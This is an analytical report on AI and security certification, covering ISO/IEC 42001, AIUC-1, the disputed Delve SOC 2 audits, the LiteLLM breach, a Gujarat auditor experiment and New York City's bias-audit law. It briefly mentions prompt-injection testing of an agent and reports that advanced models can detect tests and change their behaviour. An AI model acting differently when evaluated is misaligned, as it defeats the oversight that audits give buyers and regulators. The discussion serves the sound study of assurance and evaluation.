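### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023, follows the same general plan as ISO 45001. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, allocate responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and decide how to treat them. The organisation must also assess what its systems could do to individuals and to society, keep records, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, documentation and the reporting of concerns. The organisation records which controls it applies and why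 it has left out the others.

One of the controls requires the organisation to define how it will test its AI systems and what criteria it will use. The organisation chooses the pass mark, and the auditor confirms that it has one and applies it. A vendor of hiring software could decide that its tool may select men at a somewhat higher rate than women, give its reasons, and still comply with the standard.

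The organisation also sets the scope of its management system, and the certificate states that scope. A vendor might include all its products, only its recruitment software, or only the AI that its own staff use. The auditor can object to a scope that misrepresents the business, but a narrow scope is legitimate if it is accurate.

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certification bodies, sets the audit cycle. At the initial audit, auditors first review documents and readiness, then check whether the management system works in practice. They return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers part of the system, and carry out a full recertification audit before the certificate expires after three years. A company must correct major failures before it can receive the certificate, and the certifier can later suspend or withdraw it. If a software vendor releases several new models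 between visits, the auditor would look at how the company handles such changes, perhaps with a sample of them, but need not test any of the models.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 also forbids clients from using the certification mark on a product, or in any way that suggests the product itself has passed. Sensiba, an audit firm with a commercial interest in a rival certificate for AI agents, fairly points out that ISO/IEC 42001 governs how an organisation manages AI but does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work.

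The number of accredited certifiers is growing. CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reports that Aprio, a large US accounting and advisory firm, received accreditation in April 2026. More choice should lower prices, but it also makes strict auditors easier to avoid.

### Which parts of the safety result apply to AI

The American injury study was possible because a law required employers to report injuries whether or not they held a certificate. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, point out that the US has no standardised, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures. Volunteers maintain an AI Incident Database, but it lacks the authority and coverage of an official register. It would also be a poor basis for comparing certified and uncertified companies, because large companies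 are probably more likely both to hold certificates and to attract press reports when something goes wrong. Without better records, a claim that ISO/IEC 42001 certificates reduce AI incidents has to rest on analogy with other fields or on certified companies' own reports.

Many AI harms are also harder to recognise than an injury. A worker who breaks an arm usually knows where it happened, but an applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly ranks at the bottom gets the same rejection as other unsuccessful applicants. Most such cases would therefore go unreported, even if the law required incident reports, unless someone examined the tool's decisions in bulk.

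Hazards at work tend to be stable. A guard fitted to a press this year will still protect people next year, and an auditor who has visited fifty factories knows what to look for. But a vendor can replace the model inside a hiring tool overnight, and its customers can start using the tool for jobs nobody tested it on. The safety studies give some reason to think the setting matters, although their results differ on how. Lafuente and Abad's *Analysis of the relationship between the adoption of the OHSAS 18001 and business performance* found a greater effect on accidents in manufacturing than on construction sites or in offices, while the Ontario study found an effect only in construction.

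An employer usually bears part of the cost of a workplace injury, through lost working time and higher insurance premiums, and controls the place where it happens. An AI vendor's certificate covers the vendor, but the harm occurs at the customer's premises or to members of the public, and the vendor may never hear of it. A management system that collects complaints and traces their causes works less well if the injured people do not know they have anything to complain about.

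Safety certification's effect on the organisation itself is the finding most likely to apply to AI. In Denmark, certified and uncertified workplaces differed most in how far they integrated safety into ordinary management, with average scores of 87 and 60. A company that had nobody in charge of AI risks before certification will at least have somebody afterwards. Certified Danish workplaces also reported doing more about less visible problems such as bullying and stress, which critics had expected certification to draw attention away from. Management systems may therefore help with hazards that are hard to count, but predicting a 20% reduction in AI harm would be a guess.

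### AIUC-1 and the accountants

AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, such as updating records or contacting customers. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification, auditing and insurance. Schellman, which audits companies for the certificate, argues that agents need their own standard because one wrong action can set off others across connected systems. According to Sensiba, AIUC-1 combines a review of documents with technical tests of the agent, and AIUC updates it every quarter. Frequent updates suit a technology that changes quickly, but they also mean that certificates issued a year apart may be based on different tests.

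The accounting firm KPMG obtained the certificate in August 2026 for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's professionals by voice and summarises what they know. KPMG (2026) reported that the platform went through more than 900 technical tests, which covered false statements, unsafe content and prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in the material an agent reads. The new certificate covers a named product and complements the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate KPMG already held, which covers how the firm manages AI.

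This is much closer to what a buyer wants to know, but a buyer cannot learn from the number of tests how often the agent failed them or how often it would fail in use. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG executive, told CFO Dive that the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but did not eliminate risks. The certificate also does not cover KPMG's other agents.

Insurance could improve the incentives. TRUSTe lost nothing directly when a certified site sent spam, but an insurer that covers a badly tested agent has to pay claims, so it has a reason to test carefully and to charge more for agents that do poorly. This works only if the company that decides on certificates also loses money on claims. If AIUC earned fees from certification and another insurer bore the losses, the usual conflict of interest would return. The policy's scope also matters, because insurance against a client's financial losses gives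 the insurer little reason to worry about job applicants who never sue.

The same audit firms serve both markets. Schellman was the first certifier that the US accreditation body approved for ISO/IEC 42001, and it then became the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1. Its experience with one standard should help it audit against the other, but its enthusiasm for either is not independent evidence of quality.

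In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, joined AIUC in offering what they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), the offering combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an accountant's report on how a company protects data. The AICPA's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, called it a "first-of-its-kind assurance certification".

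The partnership gives AIUC-1 access to a profession that companies already trust with their accounts. Accountants have experience checking whether a control operated as described, but judging whether a test of an AI agent was hard enough takes different skills. A focus on "business risk" may also miss some harms. It covers an agent that leaks a client's files, but an agent that quietly disadvantages some applicants may create very little risk for the company that uses it.

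### The proposal to certify outcomes

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certifiers to examine how AI systems affect people after release. In a paper the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026, they distinguish responsible AI, which concerns internal processes, from trustworthy AI, which concerns real-world results that outsiders can verify. They argue that a company with good processes currently has no convincing way to show that it gets good results.

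They argue in part, following Akerlof, that careful developers earn no premium because buyers cannot tell them from careless ones. Investors have the same trouble. In a survey they cite of 56 venture capital practitioners, 73% thought companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. Voluntary disclosure does not solve this, because a company that publishes its system's weaknesses gives competitors and lawyers material to use against it, and it can avoid that by keeping quiet.

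They also criticise what assessors measure. Most tests take place before release and examine the model alone, without its users, safeguards and setting. Advanced models can increasingly detect tests and adjust their behaviour. Nearly all existing measures concern harm, so a system can pass them all without benefiting anybody.

To support the case, Papakonstantinou and colleagues graded ten existing instruments as strong, partial or none. They mention eight dimensions in the text, but their table has seven. Five of these matter most here.

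| Instrument | Real-world impact | Measurement | Assurance | Life cycle | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation and assessment tools | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | None |
| OECD principles and guidance | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
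| ISO/IEC 42001 | None | Partial | Strong | Strong | None |
| HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark | None | Strong | Partial | Partial | None |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| IEEE CertifAIEd, a certification programme | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label, a Swiss consumer label | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong |
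| Companies' own toolkits | Partial | Strong | None | Partial | None |

No instrument received a "strong" for real-world impact, and ISO/IEC 42001 received a "none", which is consistent with its focus on management. Its "none" for market signal is harder to accept, because Workday and KPMG both announced their certificates publicly, presumably expecting customers to notice. It would be more accurate to call the certificate a market signal that carries little information about results. Some of the other low grades don't indicate failure, since nobody designed the NIST framework or a Stanford benchmark to help shoppers compare products.

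The proposed certificate would have tiers, the lowest resting on evidence that many companies already collect and the higher ones requiring better evidence of good outcomes. Papakonstantinou and colleagues borrow the tiers from medicine, where a randomised trial counts for more than an expert's opinion, and from LEED, a rating system for green buildings with four levels. A LEED building can make up for a weakness in one area with strength in another. An AI certificate would need a firm minimum for safety, so that popularity with users could not compensate for bias, and the proposal does include a minimum standard for risk.

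### Can anyone measure the outcomes?

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that leading AI developers can already measure outcomes, because they have test results, monitoring logs, incident records and reports from deliberate attempts to break their systems. They say certifiers would only have to standardise and verify this evidence.

That answer works for the lowest tier, but much of its evidence comes from model tests and records of internal process, the kind of evidence they criticise elsewhere in the paper. A certificate based on it might be better organised than ISO/IEC 42001 but provide little more information about results. They acknowledge that there is no mature, widely adopted set of measures for benefits. Most vendors also lack the resources of a leading developer. A small company that sells hiring software may have no information about what happened to the people its customers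 rejected.

Rare but serious harms also create a statistical problem. To be 95% confident that a system causes serious harm in fewer than one in 10,000 uses, a certifier would need to observe about 30,000 uses without a single case, and be sure that it would have noticed one. If the vendor then changed the model substantially, the earlier observations might no longer apply. For common harms such as unequal selection rates, data accumulate much faster, so certifying outcomes is more realistic.

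The workplace studies show how outcome figures can mislead. Anyone who certified Spanish companies by their fatal accident rate would have favoured offices over building sites. Likewise, more patients will die in cases handled by an AI system for hospital emergencies than in cases handled by one for routine appointments, so a certifier has to compare each system's outcomes with what would have happened without it. Iranian workplaces may also have left injuries unregistered, and a company whose certificate depends on its incident records has a reason to record fewer incidents. Outcome certification therefore needs assessors who collect some of the evidence themselves, which costs more than checking a company's files.

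Papakonstantinou and colleagues insist on assessors with no conflict of interest, public-interest governance, and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results. They do not specify who would pay for certification. If applicants paid certifiers of their choice, these safeguards would have to overcome the same incentive that weakened TRUSTe's screening.

### Should the law do it instead?

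Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that law has more power and democratic authority than a voluntary scheme, but they argue that law moves too slowly for AI and that buyers can use certificates in the meantime. In their plan, regulation sets the minimum, standards turn it into technical specifications, and certifiers verify that companies meet them.

The layers are compatible in principle, but a voluntary certificate can delay regulation, and some of TRUSTe's founders preferred their certificate to privacy rules. Legal recognition is also risky, because a regulator that excuses certified AI systems from its own checks takes on the certifier's mistakes. Denmark exempted certified workplaces in general from inspection, and the survey suggests that a few of them were among the worst. Random inspections of certificate holders would reduce that risk and provide data on how good the certifiers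 are.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a Connecticut law, signed in June 2026, as early evidence that legislators see the need. The law creates a pilot programme in which independent verification organisations assess whether AI systems meet safety and governance objectives set by the state. This example supports outside verification against public objectives more than it supports a scheme in which the certification industry defines the objectives itself.

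They think the most practical objection is that buyers may not care enough about the certificate, because they choose on price, convenience, speed or brand. Their remedy is to build it into procurement rules, investors' checks and insurance prices, as happened with SOC 2. Large customers began to demand SOC 2 reports from suppliers, and a voluntary report became close to compulsory without any legislation. But a supplier that needs the report to make a sale has a strong reason to look for the quickest and cheapest way to get one.

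## Disputed security audits at Delve and an experiment in paying auditors differently

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's signed opinion on how well a company protects its customers' data. In March 2026 an anonymous group accused Delve, a start-up that helped companies get these reports quickly, of arranging audits in which nobody had really checked anything. Delve denies it. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because nobody independent has tested the companies again. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists did repeat auditors' work to measure how often auditors misreport when the companies they audit choose and pay them.

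### What a SOC 2 report covers

SOC stands for "System and Organization Controls". Accountants have issued SOC reports since 2011 under the AICPA's standards. A SOC 2 report is an attestation report rather than a certificate. The company describes its system and lists its controls, which are measures such as encrypting laptops or removing a departing employee's access. The accountant then tests the controls and gives an opinion on them. The report can cover security, availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy.

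In a Type I report, the accountant considers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period of months. If a company says it removes access within a day of an employee's departure, the accountant would examine the procedure for a Type I report. For a Type II report, the accountant would also take a sample of former employees and compare the dates they left with the dates their access was removed.

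The opinion at the front and the list of tests and results must be the accountant's own work. The company writes the description of its system and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The dispute over Delve is largely about who wrote which part.

The AICPA intends SOC 2 reports for readers who know enough about the system to interpret them, but purchasing departments often treat the report as a pass. Clarence Chio, whose company Coverbase sells software for checking suppliers, argues in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) that buyers ask whether a supplier has a SOC 2 report when they should ask whether the supplier does what the report describes. Jeff Brown, an adviser quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), says that even a Type II report never guaranteed security, because it covers selected controls during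 a limited period.

### The market for quick reports

Only accountants can sign a SOC 2 report, but dozens of software vendors sell tools that help companies prepare for one. An accountant can connect one of these tools to a client's systems and collect evidence automatically instead of asking for dozens of screenshots.

About a month before the accusations against Delve, accountants complained in the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* that some vendors promised results within weeks or even hours. These vendors passed clients to networks of accounting firms, often small ones, and a few firms could sign very large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman said that five reports from such a source would be identical except for the client's logo.

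O'Brien and the other accountants compete with the firms they criticise, so they have a commercial reason to say that cheap work is bad. But the incentive they describe is real. An accountant who finds fault with an ordinary client risks losing one fee, while one who gets hundreds of clients from a single software vendor risks losing them all if the vendor wants quick, favourable reports.

### What the anonymous group alleged

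Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023. It raised $32 million in July 2025 at a reported valuation of $300 million, and by March 2026 it claimed more than 1,700 customers. Delve advertised AI that would get a company through SOC 2 and similar requirements in days.

In December 2025 an anonymous email told several hundred customers that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports had been publicly accessible. The following March, a group of former customers who had compared their experiences published an analysis of the files in *Delve* under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026).

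The group had 575 files, including 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II. It searched the SOC 2 reports for an awkwardly worded sentence about security software on laptops and other devices, and found it in 493 of them. Another sentence, with a grammatical mistake, appeared in 492. Chio and others described this as 493 nearly identical reports, but the search doesn't show that, since two reports can share a sentence and differ elsewhere. DeepDelver also makes the stronger claim, saying that customers contributed only a signature, a few paragraphs about the company, a network diagram and an organisation chart, and that everything else came from Delve's template.

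A more serious allegation is that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions in advance. Some customers had not yet supplied their description, diagram or signature, but according to DeepDelver, their drafts already contained the tests, the test results and a favourable final opinion, in the same wording as hundreds of other drafts. The blanks alone do not prove that nobody had tested anything, because an auditor might have received evidence through Delve's software before the customer wrote its description. Identical results and wording across hundreds of companies are harder to explain if the tests were genuine.

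All 259 Type II drafts included a sentence saying that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because none had been reported, and the same word was missing from it every time. DeepDelver concedes that 259 companies might have gone three months without a breach. If each company independently had a 99% chance of doing so, the chance that all 259 would is about 7%.

Other passages are less plausible as findings. All 259 drafts also stated that the company had made no significant changes to important staff or their roles. Even if 95% of companies make no such change in three months, the chance that all 259 made none is less than two in a million. Every draft reported that the company had lost no customers whose data it would have had to delete. These statements were almost certainly default text, though an auditor may have corrected them before signing.

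DeepDelver also describes how one member's company prepared for its audit. Delve's software offered ready-made board minutes, ten standard risks and three invented security incidents for a practice exercise, all of which the customer could accept with a click. A public "trust page" listed security measures before the company had done any work. The author admits that the company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate and said nothing when Delve's software gave a potential client false answers about security.

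The company in this account was therefore a willing customer until the reports stopped helping it make sales. Some large buyers never opened its report. Others asked for evidence to support the report, such as the results of a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. The company had paid for such a test but never received one, and it lost several sales.

Delve's low price should have been a warning. The company first asked for $15,000 and eventually accepted $6,000, which was to include SOC 2, ISO 27001 (an international standard for managing information security) and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the penetration test had taken all $6,000, that would have paid specialists only $30 an hour.

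### Delve's answer

In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, published on 20 March, Delve said that it did not conduct audits or issue reports. According to the company, its software collected information, gave auditors access to the evidence and produced a draft for the customer to edit. Licensed auditors then tested the controls independently and issued the final report. Delve also said that customers could choose their own auditor, that the templates came from auditors, and that similar wording was normal when companies used the same set of controls. It described the ready-made minutes and forms as starting points that customers were responsible for correcting.

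Four days later Delve offered customers free new audits and penetration tests. Kaushik apologised for the inconvenience in a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, and wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, stopping automation that interacted with audits, and making it clearer that the templates needed editing. Kaushik rejected the accusation of fraud. He wrote that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign that mixed fabricated claims with material taken out of context.

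The explanation of the leak had changed since December, when Kaushik told customers that human error had made the document public, according to the message that DeepDelver reproduces. Both explanations could be true, because someone could have copied a file that Delve had left open. In both, the spreadsheet was Delve's, so its origin is not really in dispute. How the group obtained it has no bearing on whether the auditors did their work.

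### How much the drafts prove

Delve and its accusers agree that Delve's system produced draft reports from templates, but they disagree about whether the auditors did any real testing before signing. Delve's argument about shared wording explains identical lists of controls, and perhaps identical test procedures. It explains identical results less well, because a template should leave results blank until someone has done the test. The drafts therefore give good reason to doubt the final reports, but they don't show that any particular one was false.

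Better evidence would have to come from the auditors, whose working papers should record which employees, laptops or log entries they sampled. Delve's software may also have logged when each auditor opened the evidence. If auditors regularly signed within a few minutes of receiving a draft, Delve's defence would fail. If they asked customers for more evidence and changed the results, the accusation would be much weaker.

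The new audits are less useful for judging whether the old ones were accurate. A customer that knows a second auditor is coming can fix its controls first, so a good result in the summer would not show that the same controls had worked in the winter. The customers' own clients need to know whether their data are safe now, so the new audits may matter more to them than the accuracy of the old ones.

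Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that three Delve customers, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, announced moves to rival platforms. In late May, Chio wrote that Delve had denied the allegations and that they remained unproven. At least one publicly traded company had reportedly relied on a Delve report when it told investors about a SOC 2 Type II audit, so if that report was false, it could also raise securities law issues.

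*Sued, Breached, and Betrayed*, an article by the vendor Captain Compliance, reports that on 1 April 2026 a plaintiff filed a class action over a data breach against Mercor, a data supplier to AI companies, alleging that it failed to maintain basic protections. The article connects Mercor with Delve and presents the alleged fraud at Delve as fact. A court could find against Mercor without deciding whether anyone had audited it properly.

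State boards of accountancy, which license accountants, are better placed to examine the auditors. Jeff Cook, a member of the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, told the Journal of Accountancy that people should report firms that do not follow professional standards to these boards. The AICPA was also considering a "SOC Quality Center", whose badge would identify good firms. Buyers would need to know how strictly the AICPA awarded the badge. *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that the AICPA was considering how technology and private equity ownership affect its independence rules. The outcome will also matter for AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents that the AICPA now combines with SOC 2.

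### The malware at LiteLLM

A few days after DeepDelver's post, LiteLLM, reportedly a Delve customer, suffered a serious security breach. LiteLLM makes software that lets developers use more than 100 AI models through one interface. On 24 March attackers published two malicious versions of its package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. The malware sent the attackers passwords and access keys from the computers of people who installed it.

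LiteLLM had advertised itself as certified to SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001, and TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled the work. The breach alone does not prove that the audits were worthless.

A SOC 2 Type II report would have covered the controls LiteLLM listed, for the system it described, during the months the auditor examined. An ISO 27001 certificate covers how a company manages information security. Neither means that attackers cannot get in. LiteLLM said the attack did not affect its hosted service or its official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software. If the SOC 2 report described only the hosted service, it would not have covered the Python package.

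The malware also came through another company's product, Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. According to LiteLLM's explanation, reported by TechInformed, its automated system for building new releases used Trivy without requiring a particular version. It could therefore accept one of the malicious versions that attackers had already published using stolen credentials. The credentials for publishing LiteLLM's package were stored where Trivy could reach them. The malicious LiteLLM packages were available for about 40 minutes.

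A careful auditor might have questioned both the stored credentials and the lack of control over the tool's version. SOC 2 includes a criterion on how a company manages risks from its suppliers. But auditors test only a sample of controls, and an honest auditor could have missed this weakness or accepted it as a reasonable risk. The attack targeted Trivy's users in general, regardless of who had audited them.

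The breach is evidence against the audit only to the extent that a proper audit would have made it less likely. Suppose companies with sham audits are one and a half times as likely to suffer such an attack as companies with real ones. A reader who had thought there was a 50% chance that LiteLLM's audit was a sham should then raise that to 60%.

With so many customers, some breaches are also likely to be coincidences. If 2% of software companies have a serious breach each year, about 34 of Delve's 1,700 customers would have one, or nearly three a month, even if all their audits were excellent. Likewise, the fact that many Delve customers had no breach does not show that their audits were real.

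Comparing LiteLLM's SOC 2 report with its systems during the audit period would be more informative. For example, if the auditor had reported testing whether LiteLLM rotated its release credentials, and LiteLLM had never rotated them, the report would be false whether or not anyone had attacked the company. LiteLLM has since said it will seek new reports from independent auditors, with help from Vanta, one of Delve's competitors.

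### When the audited company pays

DeepDelver accuses Delve of extreme misconduct, but ordinary audits also involve a conflict of interest. Companies pay for their own audits almost everywhere, so an auditor who wants to keep a client, or win others like it, has a reason to report good news. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

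Concern for their reputation may keep auditors honest under this arrangement, but only if the people who read their reports can tell which auditors are honest. An auditor known for honesty can charge more because buyers believe its reports, and it has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors earned higher prices even in Gujarat. But when buyers only check that a supplier has a report, a reputation for leniency attracts more business.

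Duflo and colleagues cite evidence from credit ratings that suggests fees affect judgement. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. A comparison between two agencies cannot show what would happen if the same auditor worked under different terms, but the experiment in Gujarat could.

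### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, industrial plants in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires an audit firm, whose staff visit three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. The auditors send their report to the state's pollution regulator.

The scheme had several safeguards that people suggest for AI audits. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their approval every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify firms that filed inaccurate reports. But plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry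 out. At the price plants paid, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements.

With the regulator's cooperation, Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 continued as before.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned an auditor at random |
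| Payment | The plant paid a price it had negotiated | A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on auditors | Very few | Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | Added in the second year |

The repeat measurements, or back-checks, were unannounced. Staff from engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same points, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Near the end of the experiment, they also checked some plants audited under the usual system, whose auditors had not been told that back-checks were possible.

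To score an auditor, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant. They divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-check readings, a measure of how widely those readings varied, so that they could combine pollutants measured in different units. They averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant that the auditor matched the back-checks on average, and a negative score meant that the auditor had reported too little pollution. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

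### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney gases, but back-checks showed that 59% exceeded it. The false readings clustered just below the limit, where a plant could pass without its results looking suspiciously good. Auditors reported 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, but back-checks found only 19% in that range.

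The same pattern held across all the pollutants. The following percentages come from the researchers' regression estimates for the last round of visits.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. The improvement cannot have come simply from hiring more honest people, because some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one.

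About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could also have been due to chance.

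Pollution fell without much change in compliance because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator rarely took severe action against plants slightly over the limit. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's power. Once auditors reported honestly, the worst polluters therefore had much more reason to clean up than moderate ones did.

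The estimate for pollution is less certain than the one for false reports. It depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations. They tentatively estimate the new system's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300.

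### Which of the four changes worked?

Every plant in the new system got central payment, random assignment, back-checks and pay for accuracy together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of central payment from the effects of the other three changes. It therefore does not prove that companies should not pay their own auditors. Testing every combination of the four would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, too few for reliable estimates.

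The pollution that auditors reported under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but the evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomise the bonus, and something else might have changed at the same time.

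Back-checks may also have helped. Late in the experiment, auditors under the usual system became more accurate after the engineers had recently checked one of their plants, probably because they realised that their other plants might be checked too.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Higher pay without checks would let auditors keep the extra money and continue to invent readings. Checks would have less effect if plants still chose their auditors, because lenient firms would still attract clients. If auditors were assigned at random but their fees were not controlled, the fees could be too low to cover the measurements. This reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment did not test it. Payment by the audited party also does not always make a certification scheme unreliable. BBBOnline, the stricter of the two privacy seals, charged the websites it certified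 and still showed no clear sign of attracting bad ones.

### Copying the scheme for AI audits

The back-checks would be the hardest part to copy for AI audits. An engineer can run a standard test on a waste water sample and compare the result with the auditor's, but no test gives a single measure of how safe an AI system is. Two competent, honest teams can test the same system, choose different questions and reach different conclusions.

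Some parts of an AI audit are easier to repeat than others. If an auditor reports that a hiring tool selected 10% of men and 9% of women, a second auditor can recalculate both rates from the same records. A second accountant can also recheck many SOC 2 controls, for example by looking up whether a former employee's access ended on the recorded date. Repeating a test of the model itself is harder because the vendor would have to keep an exact copy of the version the first auditor examined. The second team would also need to run each test many times, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

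Where no agreed measurement exists, a regulator could test auditors by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. For AI, the regulator could have specialists alter a copy of a hiring tool so that it marks down applicants with career gaps, then give the copy to an auditor as if it were an ordinary product. An auditor who found 12 of 20 planted faults would probably miss many real ones of a similar kind. The method measures an auditor's skill only at finding the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant, but it works even if nobody knows how safe the original system is.

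Paying auditors for accuracy could do harm if the regulator copied the Gujarat formula too closely. An auditor whose pay depended on agreeing with a second examiner would lose money by reporting a new danger that the second examiner had missed, and so would have a reason to run the obvious tests and ignore anything unusual. A bonus for agreement suits fixed calculations such as selection rates, while a bonus for finding planted faults would be better for open-ended work.

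Random assignment needs enough auditors and enough clients. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of broadly similar plants, so a firm could start work with little preparation. An auditor may need weeks to understand a complicated AI system, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for audits with high start-up costs. There might be enough vendors of hiring tools for such a scheme, but only a few companies develop the most advanced models, and they largely set the terms on which outside evaluators get access.

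Someone would also have to collect the money and set the fee. In Gujarat, the researchers could work out a fair price from the regulator's charges for each type of sample. There is no comparable price list for AI audits, and a fixed fee that was too low would again give auditors a reason to skip work. If repeating an audit cost as much as doing it the first time, back-checking one in five would raise the total cost by only about 20%.

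The plants in Gujarat could not switch to an easier scheme because the law required the audit, and the regulator had cut off power or water to about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment. SOC 2 reports and AI certificates are mostly voluntary, so a vendor that was assigned a strict auditor could switch to another certificate. A government could prevent that by making the audit compulsory, and large buyers or insurers could do much the same by accepting only reports from auditors they had assigned.

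## New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools

Unlike a SOC 2 report, a bias audit is legally required for New York City employers that use certain software to screen people for jobs or promotions. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers comply by completing a short list of steps, regardless of the audit's results.

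### What the law requires

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that employers and employment agencies may not use a covered tool unless they ensure it has been audited for bias and give the required notices.

The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The department's rules define that phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

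1. It must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity every year.
2. It must post a summary of the latest audit on its website.
3. It must tell candidates ten business days in advance that it will use the tool, and what qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

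The law puts its duties on the employer, not the vendor that built the tool, whereas the EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for hiring systems on the developer. Many vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did.

### How auditors calculate an impact ratio

The main result of the audit is an impact ratio for each group. The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool selects. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) requires auditors to divide each rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the rates are 0.5 and 0.3, and the women's impact ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

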